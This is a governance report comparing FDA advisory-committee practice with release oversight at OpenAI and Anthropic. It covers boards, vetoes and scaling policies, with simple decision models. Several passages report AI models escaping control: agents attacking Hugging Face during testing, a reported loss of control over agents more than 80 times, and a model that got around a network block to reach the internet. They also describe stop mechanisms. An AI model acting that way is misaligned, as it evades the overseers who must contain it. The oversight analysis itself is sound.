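The second column leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced. The FDA looks more cautious than its advisers after one year, but less cautious by the end. Many of the late approvals may not have overruled the advisers, though. Among approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a yes vote and 700 days after a no vote, and the longer wait left time for new evidence. The FDA rarely called the committees back to judge that evidence.

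High agreement between the advisers and the FDA doesn't prove that the votes had much influence. Daval and colleagues point out that advisers may be predicting what the agency already planned to do, or that the agency may organise a meeting to favour the answer it wants. These figures also don't show who was right when the advisers and the agency disagreed.

### Eteplirsen: a director against her reviewers

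Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal genetic disease that destroys muscle, make almost none of the protein dystrophin. Sarepta Therapeutics designed the drug eteplirsen to restore some of it. The main study had twelve patients. The FDA considered both ordinary and accelerated approval. It can grant accelerated approval if a drug's effect on a laboratory measure is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, but the company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial.

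In April 2016 the advisory committee heard 52 public speakers, nearly all in favour of the drug. It voted 7–3 against ordinary approval, with three abstentions, and 7–6 against accelerated approval (Brennan, 2016, *FDA Panel Votes Against Approval for Sarepta DMD Drug*). Three of the six votes for accelerated approval came from the consumer representative and two patient representatives. The FDA's review team unanimously opposed approval.

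Janet Woodcock, who headed the FDA's drug centre, overruled them all. She had told the committee that regulators work hard to avoid approving a useless drug but give little thought to rejecting one that works, which this report calls a false block. She added that patients bear most of the consequences of that mistake.

After the vote, Sarepta supplied measurements from another study, in which dystrophin had risen by an average of 0.22% to 0.32% of the normal level. Both sides accepted that the rise was real but disagreed about whether it was large enough. Unger thought it would take a level of 10% or more to affect the disease, while Woodcock rejected any such minimum, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*. No regulation defined "reasonably likely", so Woodcock both set the approval threshold and applied it. She also argued that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" to keep studying this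 drug and similar ones. A policy written beforehand could have settled whether a company's finances should count.

Unger appealed to the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf. A board chaired by Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, found that Unger had had an adequate chance to make his case, but its rules let it judge only the procedure. It noted that only Woodcock had reviewed his scientific objections and that she had "resolved the conflict in her own favor", and it urged Califf to review the science himself or convene experts. Borio added that she found the data inadequate. Califf deferred to Woodcock. CQ Roll Call reported that he didn't think a political appointee should alter her decision. He also concluded that she had not given in to outside pressure, according to BioPharma Dive. The FDA approved the drug in September 2016.

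Borio also describes how Woodcock lost some of the advice available to her. On 4 May, before the reviewers had finished even their draft reviews, she told them she intended to approve the drug. When she later circulated her reasoning, which included points some of them had never seen, most of those who replied offered only factual corrections. One reviewer who knew the relevant research well said nothing because the decision seemed already made. Any sole decider could avoid this mistake by keeping her opinion to herself until the written reviews are finished.

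The decision soon affected other cases. Sarepta sought approval for a second drug, golodirsen, on the same kind of laboratory measure, and Unger objected again. Another senior official granted Sarepta's appeal but criticised the company for not running eteplirsen's confirmatory trial on time, according to Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta's Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*. More than eight years after eteplirsen's approval, Policy & Medicine (2025) still described that trial as delayed, so the evidence meant to show whether Woodcock or her reviewers had been right was still missing.

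### Aducanumab: a vote on a different question

The two main trials of Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab had conflicting results. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no and one was uncertain.

The FDA approved the drug anyway on 7 June 2021. *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (Dunn, 2021) explained the decision to the committee's chair the same day. The agency had switched to accelerated approval because the drug reduced amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain, and officials judged this reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The committee had seen the plaque data but had not directly discussed accelerated approval. The FDA could therefore say that it had decided a different question rather than rejected the committee's answer. An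 AI company could do the same by asking its advisers about a full release and then announcing a limited one.

Three committee members resigned within days of the Aduhelm approval. One, David Knopman, was not among the eleven who voted. Another, Aaron Kesselheim, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history", according to Fierce Biotech's *Harvard's Kesselheim quits AdComm over FDA's Aduhelm approval*. Kesselheim had also sat on the eteplirsen panel, and he later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues.

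Two committees of the House of Representatives then spent 18 months investigating. They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and other contacts between the FDA and Biogen, according to House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022). They also found that the agency and the company had worked closely together on the document prepared for the outside advisers, Common Dreams reported. The FDA replied that its job requires frequent contact with companies and that an internal review had found its staff's conduct appropriate, according to Fortune (2022). The advisers voted against the drug even though Biogen had helped write the document they read.

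Biogen had priced the drug at $56,000 a year. Medicare and other insurers refused to cover it, and Biogen's chief executive resigned, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Federal investigation blames FDA, Biogen for Aduhelm scandal*. By early 2025 the drug was off the market.

These two approvals are not typical. The health department's inspector general examined 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about only three, according to Fierce Pharma's *Government watchdog recommends tweaks to FDA accelerated approval program*. The three were eteplirsen, aducanumab and Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth.

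### Fewer meetings and new officials

In 2025 the FDA went against three of seven committee votes, compared with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. In two of those three cases, it approved the drug after a no vote. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend, since three or more departures would happen about 9% of the time even if the true rate had stayed at 16%.

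The fall in the number of meetings is clearer. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug centre, said he was considering ending meetings on individual drugs because "I don't think they're needed", though he later seemed to back away from the idea. No committee met to discuss a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA to end 9-month advisory committee drought*, a senior official defended the change, saying that the meetings were slow and costly and that some panellists didn't do the reading. When meetings resumed, the cancer committee voted 6–3 against one AstraZeneca drug and 7–1 for another.

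The people in charge also changed. Tidmarsh resigned in November 2025, and his successor, Richard Pazdur, left within weeks of accepting the job. Vinay Prasad, who ran the centre for vaccines and other biological products, refused in February 2026 to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine. After he left, the vaccine got a committee meeting. The commissioner, Marty Makary, left too, and the acting leaders scheduled more meetings for the summer, according to BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms*. One of the committees due to meet in July had only four standing members, so the agency had to invite temporary ones. Replacing a sole decision-maker can evidently change how much outside advice an organisation seeks, even if its written rules stay the same.

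### What a vote adds when it doesn't bind

A public vote can make an override costly for the person who decides. Suppose that going against it has a cost $c$ for her, measured in the same units as the gain $g$ and the loss $L$. After a no vote, she releases only if $pg-(1-p)L-c\ge0$, which gives

$$p\ge\frac{L+c}{L+g}.$$

With $g=1$ and $L=9$, her usual threshold is 0.9. If $c$ is 0.5, it rises to 0.95 after a no vote and falls to 0.85 after a yes vote, when $c$ applies to holding instead of releasing. If $c$ is more than 1, she never releases after a no vote, so the advisers have a veto in practice.

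A public vote therefore makes a release board safer only if the advisers judge well. In July 2026 an FDA panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or helpful (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). An official who wanted to refuse would now have to explain why she was stricter than her own advisers.

The aducanumab case suggests that overriding advisers can provoke a strong backlash, although the drug's price probably caused some of the anger. The backlash also came too late to prevent the approval. The public vote did give journalists, Congress and insurers a clear record that the experts had not been convinced. An advisory vote inside an AI company wouldn't have this effect if nobody outside learned the result.

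A decider can also avoid having to overrule a vote by not asking for one. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) reports that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to an advisory committee before approval fell from 59% to 6% over about a decade. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review, concludes that the agency avoids calling advisers back before controversial reversals in order to protect its reputation. That is possible, but the voting records don't show motive, and Daval and colleagues suggest more ordinary reasons for the overall decline, such as the work each meeting takes. A company that wants this check should make the vote automatic for its most capable models. Someone other than the decider should choose the advisers and write the question, which should describe the exact form of release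 being considered.

### What a release board would lack

The biggest difference is that AI developers often decide what counts as adequate evidence about their own products, while drug companies don't. A release board that copied the FDA's advisory vote and single decision-maker, but not its rules of evidence, would lack much of what makes the FDA's system work.

The eteplirsen case shows that those rules can help even when reviewers are overruled. A 2013 article had claimed a marked rise in dystrophin, based on Sarepta's first study. The FDA had three pathologists reread the images without knowing when each sample was taken, and the results were much less favourable. For the later study, FDA staff watched the laboratory measurements. By the end, Woodcock and Unger agreed on the size of the effect and disagreed only about whether it was enough. Members of a release board without such rules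 may have to argue in a single meeting about whether the tests were any good, what they showed and how much risk to accept.

The FDA can also try to withdraw an accelerated approval if the confirmatory trial fails, much as an AI company can shut down a hosted model. But eteplirsen's late trial suggests that a developer may delay gathering evidence that could end its sales. A conditional release should therefore expire on a fixed date unless the developer produces the missing evidence by then.

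## OpenAI's advisory group, chief executive and board

Under OpenAI's written procedure, as at the FDA, a group of experts advises and one person decides. At OpenAI that person is the chief executive, whose company gains from a release, but the board of directors can reverse the decision. The board's override is therefore the main protection against a chief executive who is too eager to release a model. OpenAI's history gives some idea of what an override needs to work.

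### Who advises, who decides and who can reverse

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a policy on models that could cause catastrophic harm. The first version, published in December 2023, created a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company to review the evidence and recommend what to do (OpenAI, 2023). The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision, and the board may reverse it or order a different course. The April 2025 version keeps all three roles (OpenAI, 2025).

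The advisory group can't hold up a release by withholding its advice. Under both versions, the chief executive can decide without it, and the group has no ability to "filibuster". The chief executive also appoints the group's members and chair, and the chair makes any final decisions the group needs. Neither version mentions a vote or a record of minority opinions. In the model by Wong and colleagues, a strict decider learned from her advisers because she saw each of their votes, whereas OpenAI's chief executive may see only the chair's conclusion.

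The group has more control over the evidence. It decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, and it can ask for further tests, including expert red-teaming and outside evaluations. NASA's engineers had no such authority when they wanted photographs of Columbia's wing. But OpenAI's chief executive could still decide before the results arrived.

The two versions differ most in what the board learns without asking:

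| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive or delegate |
| Board can reverse it | Yes | Yes |
| Documents for the board | Sent without the board having to ask | Board has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports |
| Monthly risk report to the board | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Board consulted on the group's members | Yes | Not mentioned |
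| Models OpenAI may release | Those rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards | Highly capable ones too, if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

The last row gives the chief executive much discretion. The 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not quantify "sufficiently minimize". Whoever accepts the remaining risk therefore also sets the approval threshold, as Janet Woodcock did with "reasonably likely" at the FDA.

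Another change lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to a rival, but only if this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI announces that it is doing so, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) described the change more broadly, as one that could allow OpenAI to release a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The chief executive would again judge whether a case meets the conditions, unless the board stepped in.

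Changes to the framework go through the same procedure, so the chief executive can change the rules as well as apply them. This weakens the protection a company gets from setting its thresholds before it sees the test results.

### The committee that can halt a release

The board does much of its safety work through a Safety and Security Committee. In September 2024 OpenAI made this an independent committee of directors, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman, who had sat on an earlier version, was no longer a member. OpenAI said that management would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. It also said that the committee and the full board could delay a release until their concerns were resolved. This power was close to a veto because the delay had no time limit.

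In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California strengthened the committee's power. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the change on certain conditions. The committee stays with the Foundation and can require safety measures, including halting a release that falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's board. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider the mission, not shareholders' returns.

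The committee can block a release but can't order one, whereas the full board can reverse a decision in either direction. The committee's veto is also harder for the company to abolish than anything in the Preparedness Framework, because state officials negotiated it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union, adds another board. The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the company's models in the EU, oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes". The document refers readers to the 2025 procedure for deployment decisions and doesn't specify whether the Irish directors could stop a release in Europe. Staff must present material changes to the Irish board and the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", a weaker requirement than approval. The document also sets the threshold for severe harm at 50 deaths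 or $1 billion of damage, far below the level in the Preparedness Framework.

### Formal and real authority

A board with all these rights may still decide very little. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). The paper isn't about AI, but its roles of principal and agent fit a board and its chief executive.

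In the model, the principal has the right to choose a project and the agent makes a recommendation. Each can put effort into learning which projects are good. Let $E$ be the probability that the principal learns enough to judge for herself, and $e$ the probability that the agent does. If the principal is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If only the agent is informed, she accepts the recommendation, provided that it is better for her on average than doing nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens, because a project picked at random might be a disaster. The agent therefore controls the outcome with probability

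$$(1-E)\,e.$$

The board has formal authority over every release. But if it can judge one release in ten for itself and management can judge nine in ten, management effectively decides 81% of cases and the board decides 10%. In the remaining 9%, neither knows enough to act.

In this model, closer supervision makes management work less hard on proposals, because the board may overrule them. If management gains $b$ from getting its preferred project, and its effort $e$ has a disutility of $ke^2/2$, it chooses $e=(1-E)b/k$. With $b=k$, raising the board's $E$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts management's $e$ from 0.9 to 0.5. Management's share of decisions drops to 25%, but in another 25% of cases nobody is informed. The lost effort matters less for an AI developer than for most firms, since the commercial rewards of a new model are large enough to keep people working on it. A board might still worry if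 staff put less effort into the safety evidence.

Aghion and Tirole include overload and urgency among the conditions that give subordinates more real authority, and both apply at OpenAI. In its 2025 framework, the company wrote that it could develop and deploy better models "more often than ever". Part-time directors who face more releases will be able to examine fewer of them closely.

### Five days in November 2023

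OpenAI's board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023, when it removed Sam Altman as chief executive and said that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had six members, including Altman, and four of them made the decision. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered jobs to Altman and to employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and brought him back. Within five days OpenAI announced his return, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

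Nobody seriously disputed the board's formal authority. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events and found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary. But the directors couldn't make Altman's dismissal last. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, the agent's real authority comes from knowing more than the principal. Altman's came at least as much from the people and money that would have left with him. If nearly all the staff had gone, the board would have had very little left to control.

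The board also had trouble getting information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

The 2023 removal of OpenAI's chief executive is only indirect evidence about a power to block releases. WilmerHale concluded that the removal had not arisen from concerns about product safety or security. Blocking one model for a month is also much less drastic than removing a chief executive, and few employees would resign over it. But if a chief executive ignored a block, the directors' last resort would be to dismiss him, and after 2023 anyone at OpenAI would have good reason to doubt that they could.

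### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI also ran a Deployment Safety Board jointly with Microsoft. The board reviewed either company's plans to deploy the most capable models, and its approval was supposed to come before release. Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal* described how this worked in practice in *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025).

According to Hagey, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India in late 2022 without the joint board's approval, and OpenAI's directors learned of the test only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the *New York Times* in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, then confirmed that it had used an early version of the model and that the joint board had not reviewed the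 test beforehand.

Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three GPT-4 features, and that Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Altman also reportedly told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said a later model didn't need the joint board's review. When she checked, the company's top lawyer didn't know where Altman had got that idea. These accounts rely on people who were in conflict with Altman, although Microsoft's confirmation supports the most important of them.

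None of these problems concerns how the joint board voted. A veto works only if a release can't go ahead without a recorded approval, and if someone other than the person who wants the release decides which models need approval. The 2025 framework addresses the second condition by letting the advisory group settle doubtful cases. It is weaker on the first condition than the joint board was on paper, because the chief executive can proceed without the group.

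### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra in *Path to Astra* as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in the framework. Two days later, it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations. The version for general use refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full capabilities.

If a model reaches the Critical level, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In 2025, OpenAI had not yet written that standard and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In May 2026, it said the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August, it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin (2026), after its agents attacked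 another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing in July. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by mid-November.

The company may well have set strict conditions for Astra internally. It was devoting substantial resources to safeguards by then, since Constantin puts the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%. But outsiders haven't seen the revised rulebook, so they can't compare the release with it, and it isn't clear who judged the safeguards good enough.

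OpenAI then held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont reported on 28 September that OpenAI's head of safety systems had explained why. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI posted on 18 November, confirms that the company is "holding back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when we need more time".

Under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate decided on each model, so an official who explained a decision may not have made it. For both models, the public record does not appear to show what the advisory group recommended, whether the chief executive followed its advice, or whether the Safety and Security Committee discussed the release. In the November post, OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. That wording is looser than the 2025 framework, which has the group review every deployment the framework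 covers, although a blog post doesn't change the policy.

The committee's earlier record is also unclear. Kolter told an Associated Press reporter in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed until certain safeguards were in place. He declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

### What the directors can find out

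An override is of little use to directors who don't know when to use it. Suppose that the chief executive has Boris's threshold of 0.75 and the directors have Clara's of 0.9, with every probability equally likely beforehand. As before, the models he approves are 87.5% likely to be safe on average. Overruling him has a cost to the directors, $c$, in conflict, resignations and lost trust, which lowers their threshold just as a yes vote from advisers lowered it for the official at the FDA. They block a release only if

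$$p<\frac{L-c}{L+g}.$$

With $g=1$ and $L=9$, the results depend heavily on whether the directors see the probability for each model or only the fact that the chief executive approved it:

| Cost of overruling, $c$ | Share of his approvals blocked by informed directors | Share blocked by uninformed directors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 1.5 or more | 0% | 0% |

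Uninformed directors can only accept or reject all of the chief executive's releases. On average, a release leaves them 0.25 worse off by their own measure, so they give in once a confrontation would leave them worse off than that. Informed directors can concentrate on the worst releases, and they keep some influence until a confrontation would leave them 1.5 worse off.

The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team matters because, under the 2023 framework, that team wrote the monthly report that went to the board. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI preparedness team*, then added the company's reply: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi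 Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its story by 18 August.

Both accounts have senior staff in separate teams handling subjects such as biology and cyber, but they differ on whether a preparedness team still exists above them. They agree that OpenAI reorganised the work, but the claim that it disbanded the preparedness team is unproven. Constantin argues that no single team now has an overview of all the work. Jain may have one, but then the directors depend on one executive, who works for the chief executive, to compile it for them.

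Outsiders could give the directors a second source of information. On 16 November OpenAI announced that staff from four research organisations would become "embedded assessors" inside the company. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, as saying that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

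The directors learned about the India test from the kind of conversation that these terms discourage. An employee who wants to report a skipped safety review is unlikely to want to involve the company first.

State officials have made a similar complaint. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November against the Foundation and the company, alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted correspondence, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims. A spokesperson said that OpenAI has engaged constructively with the state and published detailed reports, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

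### Time to act

Directors also need to act before the harm is done. They can reverse the release of a hosted model by having OpenAI switch it off, but only after some people have used it. The attack on Hugging Face in July raised a harder problem. The models responsible were still in testing and nobody had proposed to release them, so a board that reviews releases would have had nothing to review. According to the California Attorney General, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

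The company can now respond much faster than any committee. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a "Control Room" that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. It also reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after an incident on 20 September, in which a model in training got around a network block and reached the internet. Somebody on duty has to give the stop order, so directors can at best decide beforehand what should trigger it and who may restart the work afterwards.

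A board's veto is better placed at the restart of a training run, because a restart can wait for a meeting. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that it should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It was still working on a framework to codify this. If that framework required the committee's consent to resume training after a serious incident, the directors would decide while they could still affect the run.

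### A threat that people believe

The table above assumes that the chief executive proposes every model he likes. If he expects the directors to block anything below 0.85, he will hold back a model at 0.8 or improve it before proposing it. A credible veto can therefore change decisions without anyone using it, much as Boris's unused laboratory improved the product team's evidence in the earlier example.

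The credibility of a veto depends mainly on how much damage a confrontation would do. The events of 2023 suggest that the damage from a dismissal was very high. The conditions agreed in 2025 probably made blocking a single release less damaging, because the committee can now point to a written power, and state officials would have grounds to object if the company ignored it. The committee can also halt a model without removing anyone. But OpenAI's chief executive still sits on the board, and blocking a flagship model could cost the company billions of dollars. Nobody outside the company knows how the directors would weigh that loss against a moderate doubt about safety.

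### Was it the board or management?

The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra is only weak evidence that the board was effective, because a cautious management would have done the same alone. If management would have held such a model 60% of the time without pressure from the directors and 90% of the time with it, the hold multiplies the odds that the directors mattered by only 1.5. The true figure may be lower, since the decision became public eight days after the incident of 20 September, when any management would have been nervous.

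A decision to hold back a model is a poor test of the board's veto, because directors have nothing to block when the chief executive doesn't want to release. The release of GPT-6 Astra would be a better test, but OpenAI hasn't published enough to show whether the directors examined it and agreed, asked for the limits on its cyber abilities, or heard about it only after everything was settled.

On the available evidence, management showed restraint in the 2026 decisions, but the board's part in them is unproven. The clearest public case of the board using its power against management is still November 2023, when its decision lasted five days. The committee's formal position is now much stronger, so the override has some value, but outsiders don't yet have good reason to rely on it.

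OpenAI could settle much of this with little extra work. Its 2025 framework already commits it to publishing its reasoning for major deployments and lets employees request a summary of the advisory group's recommendation. The company could publish that summary with each release and state whether the chief executive followed the recommendation and whether the committee asked for changes. This would not require revealing technical details, and a chief executive who had to disclose overruling his advisers would think harder before doing it.

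## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, board and trust

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer both have to approve the same decisions, so on paper the chief executive can't release a model alone. The board of directors and an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust mostly receive information, though each has to approve in one special case. The arrangement's value depends largely on whether the officer makes judgments independently of the chief executive.

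### Two approvals for one release

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before a 2026 rewrite, staff wrote a report arguing that a new model was well below certain danger thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic science training make chemical or biological weapons. If staff couldn't make that case, they had to write another report showing that the company's safeguards were strong enough.

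These reports went to the chief executive and the officer, who made "the ultimate determination" and settled any question about deployment. If they chose to go ahead, they first had to share the decision, the report and the feedback on it with the board and the trust. Neither body had to approve, but the notice gave both a chance to object.

Either the officer or the chief executive could probably have blocked a release alone, because the decision belonged to both and the officer's listed duties included approving training and deployment decisions. But Anthropic wrote no rule for a disagreement between them, so a determined chief executive could have treated the officer's refusal as advice. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement of the officer or the chief executive, but this didn't settle which of them would prevail.

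The officer could also take some actions without the chief executive's agreement, such as ordering a full assessment of a model that hadn't reached the usual trigger for one, or limiting further training of a model that was just under a danger threshold.

### What a second signature is worth

An approver who is right 80% of the time, whether the model is safe or unsafe, would release 20% of unsafe models and block 20% of safe ones when deciding alone. Also requiring approval from an equally accurate colleague who judges independently would cut the share of unsafe models released to 4% but raise the share of safe models blocked to 36%, as in the series sign-off described earlier.

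Both error rates change by 16 percentage points, and the two changes are the same size at any level of accuracy. If a false release is nine times as bad as a false block, the second signature is therefore worth having unless more than 90% of the models under review are safe.

Now suppose that the officer simply copies the chief executive with probability $q$ and otherwise judges independently. The error rates become

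$$\text{unsafe released}=0.04+0.16q,\qquad \text{safe blocked}=0.36-0.16q.$$

The losses below use the same measure as before, with half of the models unsafe.

| Arrangement | Unsafe models released | Safe models blocked | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |
| Two approvers, always independent | 4% | 36% | 0.36 |
| Two approvers, officer copies half the time | 12% | 28% | 0.68 |
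| Two approvers, officer always copies | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |
| Never release | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |

If the officer copies the chief executive more than about 22% of the time, the company in this example would do better by never releasing anything. The numbers are the same if the chief executive copies the officer. Copying does harm only when the first person says yes, because a no from that person already stops the release.

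The two can also make the same mistake without copying each other, because they read the same report. If the tests miss 5% of unsafe models, so that both approvers miss them too, and the approvers' errors are otherwise independent, about 9% of unsafe models get through instead of 4%.

The officer's veto is more valuable when the chief executive is easy to convince. If the chief executive approves 95% of safe models and 50% of unsafe ones, an independent officer with 80% accuracy cuts the share of unsafe models released from 50% to 10%, but raises the share of safe models blocked from 5% to 24%. The gain would be smaller if the chief executive relaxed his own standards because he expected the officer to catch his mistakes, as Boris did when a release also needed Clara's vote.

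### The 2026 rewrite and the dropped pledge

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and amended it four times by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the two approvers but changes what they have to decide:

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers | Chief executive and officer | Chief executive and officer |
| Main question | Is the model below the danger thresholds, or are the required safeguards in place? | Do the benefits justify the risks? |
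| If the answer is no or unclear | Restrict deployment and further training | Promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Board and trust | Hear before Anthropic goes ahead | Hear after approval, but must both approve in one special case |
| Main document | Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic has dropped that pledge and now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If it is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it can make a strong safety case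 or loses its lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will wait until it matches them. In other cases it "would strongly consider" a pause.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence posted on the day of the change, pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might. Version 2.2 did contain such a warning, in a footnote about rivals passing a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was glad that Anthropic admitted the change but argued that the company had still broken promises people relied on.

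The change also makes the two approvers more important. Under the old rules, a model stayed on hold if staff couldn't make the safety case, so nobody needed the courage to stop it. Now the approvers weigh risks against benefits, which means they set the threshold as well as apply it, and a hold is more likely to need someone to say no. Anthropic still has to argue that the risks are justified, so this is less serious than the reversal before Challenger's launch.

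Anthropic may also argue that its model adds little risk because other developers' models pose the same danger. It calls this marginal risk analysis. Suppose a false release is normally nine times as bad as a false block, but rivals would cause 70% of the harm anyway. The loss from Anthropic's release then falls from 9 to 2.7. If the gain stays at 1, the approval threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.73. But if rivals would also provide 70% of the benefit, the gain falls to 0.3 and the threshold stays at 0.9. The argument therefore lowers the threshold only if rivals would account for a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. Anthropic's revenue could easily confuse this comparison, because the company earns it even when customers could have bought a similar model elsewhere.

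If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. This special case in the table gives each body a veto where Anthropic is likely to be least sure that its models are safe in absolute terms. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether marginal risk played a major role, so the chief executive and the officer probably do. The requirement applies to Risk Reports, not to each release. When Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish a risk analysis, but the policy doesn't explicitly require the board and the trust to approve it.

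Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers has needed the trust's approval. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, so their findings may arrive after the decision. Anthropic has said it will try to have the review completed before the board and the trust consider the report.

### Who controls the trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust should have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Its main power is to choose directors. In December 2023 it elected one of the five directors, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. It can now elect and remove the directors who fill a majority of the board's authorised seats, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports from the company's filing for its stock market listing.

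The trust can't dismiss the chief executive or any other employee itself. To replace the chief executive, it would have to rely on the directors it elects. Those directors can't consider safety alone, because the board of a public benefit corporation like Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the head of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The scaling policy gives that committee no role of its own.

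Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, they hold these votes through a single share and decide by majority how to cast them. Four co-founders can therefore direct the whole block.

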